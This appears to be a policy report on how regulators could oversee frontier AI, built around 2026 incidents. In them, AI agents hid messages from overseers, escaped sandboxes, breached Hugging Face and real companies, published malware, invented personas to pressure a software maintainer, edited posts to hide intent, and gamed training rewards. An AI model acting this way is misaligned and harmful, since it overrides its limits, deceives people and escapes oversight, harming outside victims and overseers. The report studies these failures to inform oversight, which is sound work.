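Some of the most useful warnings an AI developer's employee could send would concern models that no customer has used. A sector regulator could do little with them, because there would be no hospital, bank or water company to inspect. This limitation hardly matters if frontier AI can do harm only when someone uses it, since almost every use falls under some regulator or the criminal law. But if a model can also do harm while its developer is training or testing it, giving the existing regulators more money won't be enough.

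The danger of Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email lies in how it is used, because it becomes an attack only when the sender adds a malicious link. Other dangers arise at other points, and the table traces three of them from training to harm and lists who could step in at each stage.

| Stage | Help with a biological weapon | Cyberattack on a water company | Model acting outside its instructions inside its developer's systems |
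|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Release | Developer | Developer | Nobody, if the developer never releases the model |
| Preparation | DNA supplier | Maintainers of the software under attack | Developer's security staff |
| Harm | Health authority | Water company and its regulator | Developer, plus victims and police if the model gets out |

### Three routes to harm

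Suppose someone with laboratory training wants to start an epidemic and asks a model for help. The developer has the first chance to prevent it. It can leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data, train the model to refuse, and close the accounts of people who keep asking. If the model helps anyway, the person still needs materials, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to supply them. If the company fills the order, perhaps nobody will notice until people fall ill and a health authority starts tracing contacts and looking for a treatment.

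A government could require DNA suppliers to screen their orders under a rule that doesn't mention AI, and the rule would work equally well against someone who had learned from textbooks instead of a model. But it would do nothing about chemical weapons, and a supplier would see only the order, not the conversation with the model that led to it.

An attack on a water company gives more people a chance to intervene. The AI developer can refuse to help and watch for suspicious accounts. The people who maintain the company's software can fix a flaw if they hear about it in time. The water company can install the fix and keep its pumps on a separate network from its email. Its regulator can require these precautions years before any attack. The software maintainers are probably the weakest of these defences, because many of the programs that utilities rely on are maintained by volunteers, and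 no water regulator has authority over them.

The third risk can arise without a criminal or a customer being involved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes in detail how. In May and June 2026 the company was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the agents, copies of a model working on separate tasks, had no permission to use the internet or contact each other. On 12 May an agent left a note for the others in a shared system for storing software packages. Two weeks later an agent used the same system to reach the internet.

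An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled a resulting outage in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed testing. Within days, agents stuck on very hard hacking exercises had found another way to exchange messages. They shared login details they had found online, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A company alarm drew attention to them on 19 July, more than two months after the first note. Until the agents reached other companies' systems, only OpenAI could have stopped them.

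OpenAI traced much of this behaviour to training. In one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and the training process rewarded some of the cheating. The exercises made the behaviour worse, as OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer OpenAI's grading program checked for, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

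### Tests that reached real companies

After OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents and found three, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a piece of data on a simulated network and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic had told the model, Claude, that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor whose test environment Anthropic was using.

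In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, and carried on. Anthropic added in September that the model had also deleted records.

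A newer model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install packages. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model took that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

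Irregular was also working for other developers. Meta announced on 6 August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service during an Irregular test, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company, adding to worries* (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration and promised a report. Google's incidents happened earlier but came to light later. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Gemini guessed passwords to get into one system and used credentials left in a public place to enter the other two. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that Gemini had stopped when it found that the systems were real, that the companies had suffered no damage,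 and that this was not a case of misalignment.

UK AISI also had an incident in late July, but in its case the testers had deliberately left the internet connection on, because a human attacker would have one. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, the model acted against real people or organisations. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped the tests within about an hour, and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

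The total harm from these incidents was modest. Intruders took credentials and data, deleted some records, and left several companies with systems to clean up, but nobody was hurt. The testers had asked the models to hack something and had switched off many of the usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are good evidence that harm can come before release, but they provide much less evidence about how severe it could become.

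### Blaming the setup or blaming the model

Someone who thinks the danger lies in use could say that the testers told the models to attack and then failed to contain them. Anthropic took roughly this position in July, when it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's reliability in acting as people intend). It argued that Claude had reasonably mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation.

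In September Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. Its researchers had rerun the PyPI incident from various points, editing the evidence that Mythos 5 received. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after receiving hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic concluded that its models had misread the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also regretted relying on what Claude had written to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

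AISI's researchers reached a similar view of their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5.

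The best evidence that the model matters comes from giving different models the same test. In AISI's original exercise, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These numbers are small, and some runs had faulty instructions. But when Anthropic built an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. Newer models do not always behave better, though. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

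Google claims that Gemini was not misaligned, partly on the grounds that it stopped. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped, but it kept attacking in most of the researchers' reruns of that incident. Three runs that ended well are therefore weak evidence that Gemini would usually stop.

The setup clearly mattered as well. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it is surely right. Both sides are therefore partly right about the cause, but this matters less to the choice of regulator than one might expect. Even if the fault lay entirely in how people used the models, the users were AI companies, their contractor and a government institute, and no sector regulator supervises how any of them tests a model.

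### The law and the victims' defences

Criminal law applied to these companies even though no sector regulator oversaw them. In Britain it is an offence to knowingly access a computer without authorisation, and American law has a similar offence. It is difficult to prove that a person had the necessary knowledge or intention. Nothing in the developers' accounts suggests that any employee wanted a model to attack a real company, and prosecutors cannot charge a model. Victims could still sue for negligence, and their case would be stronger against a company whose staff had already seen a model reach the internet without permission. The Record noted that the incidents had raised questions about liability and what companies must disclose.

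Victims also have to know that something has happened. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion. The law can deter carelessness only if somebody discovers it, and in these cases the developer that might have been liable was often the one that discovered it.

Some defences worked well. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package. Three days before OpenAI's alarm drew attention to the agents, Hugging Face announced that it had been breached. The maintainer in the AISI case spotted the bad code. AISI was not entirely reassured, because the defences had sometimes succeeded only narrowly, thanks to an alert person. Many of the break-ins were basic, which further supports the resilience argument. Stronger passwords and fewer exposed credentials would have kept Claude and Gemini out of several of the systems they entered. They would have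 helped less against the agents at Hugging Face, because those agents exploited flaws that the company didn't know about.

None of the best defenders was acting on a sector regulator's orders. A water regulator could make a water company take similar care, but much of the damage in 2026 was done to software businesses outside the traditional regulated industries.

### Models that only their developers use

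Before releasing a model, developers test it and also use it to write code, run experiments and help build the next generation. A mistake in training can carry over into every product that later uses the model, whereas a bank employee's mistake usually affects only that bank.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* warns that if a model that behaves in unintended ways helps with safety research, later models could be less safe, potentially in ways that are hard to detect. A hospital might encounter the resulting fault years later. The medicines regulator could then order the supplier to withdraw the software, but it would have no way to find out what had gone wrong at the developer.

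A single check before staff use a model may not be enough either. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before making an earlier model, Mythos Preview, more widely available inside the company as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, when the company was monitoring internal use. The institute argues for introducing models in stages, monitoring them continuously and renewing permission to use them at intervals. A developer can do this voluntarily. If it doesn't, an outside body could intervene only if it had authority over internal use, which no sector regulator has.

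Oversight of contractors is another gap. A fault in test environments run by the contractor Irregular let models from at least three developers attack outsiders, and a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A body that oversaw developers could set minimum standards for containing tests and require each developer to check its contractors.

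However, public ownership would not guarantee that those standards were good, and officials who write containment rules for others would need to keep their own up to date. AISI accepted the risk of giving models internet access when models were less capable, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. Its monitoring was not built to watch the test in real time.

### Open weights

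A developer that publishes a model's files can no longer cut off a user, add a new filter or withdraw the model. This matters because much of the protection around a model is separate from the model. When Anthropic tested its safeguards against the incidents, it found that classifiers, programs that screen a model's work for signs of hacking, would have blocked the three main attacks. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such a program and can retrain it to remove its tendency to refuse.

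A developer can try to make the model itself less dangerous by leaving hazardous material out of its training data. A study published by UK AISI in October 2026 found this method effective and selective in open-weight models that work with proteins, but not necessarily durable once somebody trains the model further. A malicious user with the right data might therefore be able to restore some of what the developer left out.

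Rules on deployers still have some value here. A hospital that downloads a model for diagnosis answers to the medicines regulator just as it would if it rented one. It would also have to contain the model as OpenAI should have done, which would move part of the third risk from the developer to organisations that sector regulators do oversee. But somebody who downloads the same files to attack the hospital will ignore any rule on deployers, so a rule that reaches 99% of users can work well against misdiagnosis and still be nearly useless against deliberate mass harm.

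Open models also help defenders. After the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A small water company could use an open model to look for flaws in its own network without asking a developer in California to lower its safeguards. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but it had also just been attacked. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities of the models that attacked Hugging Face, which makes good defences more urgent whatever governments decide about release.

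Neither sector regulators nor a central regulator could recall a model's weights once people had copied them. A central regulator would have the advantage of being able to examine the model before release, if the developer was within its jurisdiction. So for open-weight models, the timing of regulation matters more than the number of regulators.

### Where sector oversight runs out

Sector oversight is most useful against cyberattacks on infrastructure, because a water regulator, for example, can act before harm occurs and keep demanding better security as models improve. But the regulator still depends on software maintainers to repair flaws and on AI developers to warn those maintainers when a new model is good at finding flaws, and it has no authority over either group.

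Existing regulators provide much less protection against biological weapons. The health authority acts after people have fallen ill, and even an excellent response may come too late for many of them. Compulsory DNA screening would help, but only the developer can prevent a model from giving dangerous advice, and health and laboratory regulators have no power to make the developer do so.

If a model acts outside its instructions inside its developer's own systems, sector oversight begins only if the model reaches a regulated organisation or the developer later sells it to one. Until then, oversight is left to the developer, which faces the threat of a lawsuit or prosecution. To change that, someone would need authority over training, testing and internal use.

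## What existing authorities could and could not do in 2026

In 2026 no US federal or British law put anyone in charge of how frontier developers train, test and use their models internally. American officials and campaigners therefore tried laws written for other purposes. The Commerce Department used export controls, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used consumer protection law, and nonprofit groups went to court in California. The European Commission, by contrast, had powers over frontier developers from August.

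| Authority | Legal power | When it acted | Information it got | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Export controls | Three days after a model's release | A warning from Amazon, then its own review | Two models offline from 12 June to 1 July |
| US officials, after the June executive order | None (the scheme is voluntary) | Before general release | Early sight of a model and its abilities | OpenAI limited a launch for 12 days |
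| FTC | Ban on unfair or deceptive business practices | After the testing incidents | Company documents, under compulsion | No finding yet |
| California courts | State business and computer crime laws | After the Hugging Face breach | Evidence still to come | Cases at an early stage |
| European Commission | The AI Act | After the testing incidents | Written replies from OpenAI and Anthropic | Formal investigations expected |
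| UK AISI | None | Before some releases, and after the incidents | Whatever developers agree to share | Published findings |

### Withdrawing a model with export law

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was a restricted version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected users because it was so good at hacking. The White House asked Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, for feedback. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned officials that people might be able to get around the model's safeguards. Senior officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. On the afternoon of 12 June the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model.

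The order applied only to foreigners because it relied on export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad and can also restrict sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Americans therefore lost access too, although the order did not prohibit them from using the models. That was probably better for safety, since American criminals can misuse a model as easily as foreign criminals can, but it was a side effect of the order.

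Anthropic complained that the order did not specify the national security concerns behind it. The company told AP that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Two days later, a senior official told Fox Business that the reason was the company's "recklessness" in addressing the model's vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

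This was the fastest and strongest government action against a frontier developer in 2026. It was also proactive, since officials were responding to a weakness rather than an attack. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime, arguing that officials had relied on no formal tests or agreed thresholds, had acted only after customers were using the model, and had stretched export law beyond its purpose. The officials' motives were also hard to judge because the government already had a quarrel with Anthropic.

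The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is more measured about the action, though not about the powers behind it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. It wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. This proposal is similar to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which would also prevent the use of improvised measures like this one in cases of imminent catastrophic risk.

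The review covered whether Anthropic could put the models back on the market, but it could not determine how they would behave in tests with their usual safeguards switched off. Less than a month after the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project during AISI's test. The review should not be blamed for this, because a decision about sales can do little about the risks of testing.

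### A voluntary framework

Ten days before the export controls, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a gentler arrangement. The order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A developer could then ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to come under a new framework, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the National Security Agency leads the group that designed the framework, and that developers under it give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

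The order said that nothing in the relevant section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An analysis published by Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one anyway. Doing so would have required a new law from Congress or an existing law that allowed such a scheme, and the order invoked neither.

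OpenAI, the next company to release a major model, launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic. It limited the launch to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked it to start this way, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, although the framework was still unfinished.

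The Center for American Progress calls this a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's post *What Should Be Done* (2026) agrees, though the two think tanks have very different politics. When Trump signed the order, the post's author argued that it would lead to mandatory approval before release.

The description is fair about the pressure, but a company that applies for a licence normally knows what it has to show, gets reasons for a refusal and can appeal. OpenAI received a request, and if it had refused, it would have had to guess at the consequences, with Anthropic's experience as its only guide. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described the administration's approach as a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry without spelling out the rules.

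The administration finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (2026), by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, lists what outsiders still did not know two months later, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether a participating developer may still share its models with other governments. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, since a published list of hacking tests would help both attackers and developers who wanted to train for the test. Secrecy is harder to defend for the rules on who must do what and when, because without them nobody outside the government can tell whether GPT-5.6 passed a test or officials just had no more objections.

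The voluntary framework also has gaps that publication would not close. The benchmark measures hacking, so a model that was poor at cyberattacks but good at designing pathogens might not qualify. The framework leaves out open models, including Chinese ones. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," two Chinese model families (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

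Export law would not easily fill that gap. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls on a published model can work only if officials apply them at the right points. Congress may also have limited power to regulate open models. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

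The most serious gap is that a period of access before release does not cover models a developer never plans to release. While officials were deciding in late June and early July whether to allow the public release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI was also running the research models whose agents broke into Hugging Face later in July. The framework gives officials no particular reason to ask about those agents.

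### Consumer protection

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most American industries. On 30 September, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, amid scrutiny of security incidents that had recently become public. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency sent both companies civil subpoenas on 14 October, 12 weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

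Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) says the FTC asked the two companies for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. A person familiar with the investigation told Axios that each demand runs to more than 50 pages. The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and to make senior executives testify.

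The FTC has considerable power to get information. It can go to court if a company withholds documents, whereas AISI can only ask for them. The FTC did not need a definition of frontier AI or evidence that a catastrophe was near to use this power.

The interest in marketing materials reflects the limits of the law. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. The FTC might therefore have a good case against a company that falsely told customers it tested its models in secure isolation. If the company had made no promises about its testing, the case would be harder. The FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair, meaning that it caused or was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that was not outweighed by benefits. The victims of the 2026 incidents were mostly software businesses, so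 any argument that consumers were injured would be indirect.

The FTC has often ended data-security cases with an order that requires the company to run a security programme and hire outside assessors, sometimes for 20 years. A similar order could give officials lasting oversight of how OpenAI or Anthropic contains its tests, without a new law from Congress. This is the best prospect for relying on existing law alone. But such an order would bind only companies that the FTC had investigated, and only after something had gone wrong. A new developer could make the same mistakes before the FTC acted against it.

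### Two kinds of lawsuit

A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the breach of Hugging Face violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

In the second, far more ambitious case, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

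A court is well suited to the first kind of question. It can establish what the agents did, what OpenAI's employees knew and when, and whether a law on hacking covers software that nobody told to attack Hugging Face. The parties would have to give each other documents, some of which might become public. Even if the nonprofit lost, the case could be useful, because legislators would learn that the law has a gap.

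The plaintiffs in the Public Citizen case want a court to regulate AI companies proactively, by injunction. To grant the injunction, a judge would have to decide which models count as the most advanced, what research the companies may continue, and who should check that they have stopped the rest. Those are a regulator's decisions, and a judge would make them with no technical staff and only the evidence the parties chose to present. California law also requires private plaintiffs in such cases to show that they have lost money or property, which is hard when the main harm lies in the future. The suit may still put pressure on the companies, because their executives will have to explain why they are building something they have called dangerous.

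### The European Commission's inquiries

Until August the EU's AI Office was in much the same position as AISI. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in the spring, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that requests for information and access to models would become mandatory only when the office got its full powers. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

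The Commission used its new powers within weeks. By 9 September it had sent questions on security, safety and copyright to selected developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not name the developers, and Virkkunen said it had left out some companies it was already in close contact with.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents after the summer's incidents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews. Virkkunen said the first requests to developers covered outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of. These questions address the causes of the incidents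 much more directly than the FTC's interest in marketing does.

On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise it on general-purpose models. The Commission said the panel discussed incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement. Euronews reported that the experts worried about poor security at leading developers, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

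A company under investigation by the European Commission also has protections that Anthropic did not have in June. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, rules in force since 10 August set out how the Commission gets access to a model and chooses outside experts, and how a company can see the case file and reply to preliminary findings. Such procedures take time. On 6 December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc.

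### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Commission may also lack the power to punish anyone. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to developing and testing a model. He thought it was a stretch to say that a developer had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped.

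An anonymous Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official cited Hugging Face as an example, and Bot Mutiny notes that the breach affected customers in the EU. People familiar with the Commission's thinking also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

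Scannell has the stronger argument on the wording. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as trying out a system outside a laboratory to gather data about it, which does not describe an accidental escape well. The Commission has a better case on the law's purpose. Its August announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists loss of control among the dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address. That duty would achieve much less if it did not cover tests, since developers lost control during tests in 2026.

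The companies may have a second defence. Their duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026, after the incidents. Lawyers will probably argue about whether the Commission can fine them for conduct before then.

Even if the Commission wins, the AI Office could, on the official's reading, act against OpenAI only once the company's agents had harmed someone in Europe. It could not have enforced better containment in May, when an agent left the first note for the others. The Commission compares an escaped agent to a virus that leaks from a laboratory, according to Euronews, but governments inspect such laboratories' seals and air filters before any leak. The central regulator would then only react to the risk that sector regulators handle worst. European legislators could fix this by narrowing the exemption, but the Commission cannot do so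 by interpretation alone.

### Britain without a right of access

Suppose one of the databases that Claude entered had belonged to a company in Leeds. If it held personal data, the Information Commissioner's Office could have investigated the company's security and perhaps Anthropic's conduct. The National Cyber Security Centre could have helped the company recover. The police could have opened a case but would have struggled to bring a charge. None of them could have ordered Anthropic to disconnect its other test environments from the internet or to stop using the model until it understood the problem.

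AISI nevertheless produced some of the best public evidence about the incidents. It recreated its own test, compared models from several developers, and published the results. No agency with subpoena powers had published anything comparable by December. Getting good information seems to depend as much on expertise and trust as on legal authority, which supports the government's view that voluntary cooperation is worth protecting.

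But AISI's findings had no automatic consequences. For example, it was still up to OpenAI to decide whether GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations were acceptable. If a company and the institute disagreed about such a finding, the institute could publish it and ministers could call the company.

In June, British users lost access to two of the newest models for more than two weeks, even though Britain had not passed the kind of AI law that Reynolds fears could lead to such a loss. The American order covered every foreign national, including AISI's British staff. Conner asks whether the secret framework restricts sharing with foreign governments. If it does, AISI would need Washington's agreement as well as the developer's.

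### How far the existing powers went

The American government used an old law to take Fable 5, a leading model, off the market three days after its release, and OpenAI then limited its own launch at officials' request. This is evidence that governments can act against frontier developers without new legislation. Existing powers also showed no clear disadvantage in speed, since the FTC's compulsory demands reached the companies at about the same time as those of the Commission, a specialised body with a law designed for the purpose.

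The June action was fast largely because there were no rules to follow, but a written law could be nearly as fast. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would allow a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. However, it sets a high bar, requiring an imminent catastrophic risk, and a report that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards might not have met it. Supporters of the June action who think the bar is too high would need to propose a lower one that Congress could debate.

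Published criteria also help companies that are not under investigation. When an aviation regulator grounds an aircraft because of a faulty part, other manufacturers learn which part to check. After the action against Fable 5, other developers knew that someone might be able to bypass its safeguards, which is true of most models. They did not know how serious a weakness had to be for the government to intervene, so they had little to guide them beyond the general advice to stay on good terms with officials.

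The testing incidents are a harder case for both sides. Neither the FTC nor the courts could set containment standards in advance, and the European Commission says it does not enforce its law during testing. So the record of 2026 supports new powers over testing and internal use more strongly than it supports a new institution. Congress could give those powers to the Commerce Department, and Parliament could give them to AISI. An EU-style AI Office with the same exemption for testing would not solve the problem.

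Of these authorities, only AISI, which was running the test, discovered the danger itself. Amazon warned the White House about Fable 5, Hugging Face announced its own breach, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed what their models had done. Google's May intrusions became public only in September. The power to stop a model is of limited use if officials learn of the problem months late, from the company or the victim.

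## Whether a regulator can recognise dangers before they cause harm

To prevent harm from a dangerous model, officials have to recognise the danger before anyone is hurt. The argument for a central regulator rests on the assumption that they can, given enough access to developers' information. If they can't, a regulator with the power to stop models would hold back safe ones and let dangerous ones through, and the public would face the drawbacks of early action without getting much protection.

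### What a test before release can find

In a typical test, the developer lets testers give an unreleased model tasks that would cause concern if it succeeded, such as breaking into a simulated network. The testers compare its results with those of earlier models or human experts. They may also test its safeguards by trying to persuade it to do things it has refused to do.

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a quick test of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day Anthropic released the model's restricted version to the public (METR, 2026). METR gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, partly to see how much AI research the model could do by itself. It solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, though it sometimes misread complicated instructions. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects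 lasting several weeks. The tasks were not hard enough to establish the upper limit of its abilities, so METR based this conclusion partly on the trend across earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

A regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to know what a model cannot do, which is much harder to establish than what it can do. Success at a task shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that testers asked in the wrong way or gave it the wrong tools.

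Testers are also short of time. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten business days of access to the model for a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all of this, but the assessment was much more limited than an inspection.

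A test can also miss a danger because the testers were looking for a different one. METR's June test of Mythos 5 focused on research ability. Two days after METR published the results, Amazon's chief executive warned the White House that people might get around the safeguards on the public version. In late July, AISI's testers saw the model submit malicious code to a real software project. Checking the model's research ability, safeguards and behaviour in advance would have taken at least three kinds of test.

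A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. In March METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. But METR was concerned that the model's awareness of tests might weaken Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment, according to PulseAugur, an automated news service. A model can also mistake a real system for a test. In some of the 2026 incidents, Claude attacked real companies after testers had told it that it was in a simulation.

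More realistic tests would reduce both errors, but they can be dangerous, as AISI found in July when it gave models a live internet connection.

### The record of the two government testers

AISI had tested more than 30 models by June 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards in response. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and attracting top technical staff despite paying less than private companies. This record is the best evidence that a public body can find faults early enough for developers to fix them, but it does not show how many faults AISI missed. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) points out that the institute itself said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet provide confident assurance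 that a system was safe.

AISI's access depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as that of the developers. In September the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. That is longer than METR had to test Mythos 5.1. A British law giving AISI a right of access would help if a company were reluctant, but much less if the company's own government had told it to refuse.

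The institute's funding looks more secure than its access. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords in June that ministers would give the institute the funding it needs through the spending review, but she gave no figure.

CAISI, its American counterpart, began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department created in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI while keeping the systems secure. CAISI therefore has to encourage the industry as well as test its products.

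In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as CAISI's director. It changed its mind before he had finished joining (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall has since left, and so has Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI alignment.

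The June draft in Congress that became the FRONTIER Act would have strengthened CAISI by authorising $100 million a year for three years and letting it pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale. The July bill does not mention CAISI, and the new office it relies on would start without the working relationships that testers build with developers over several years.

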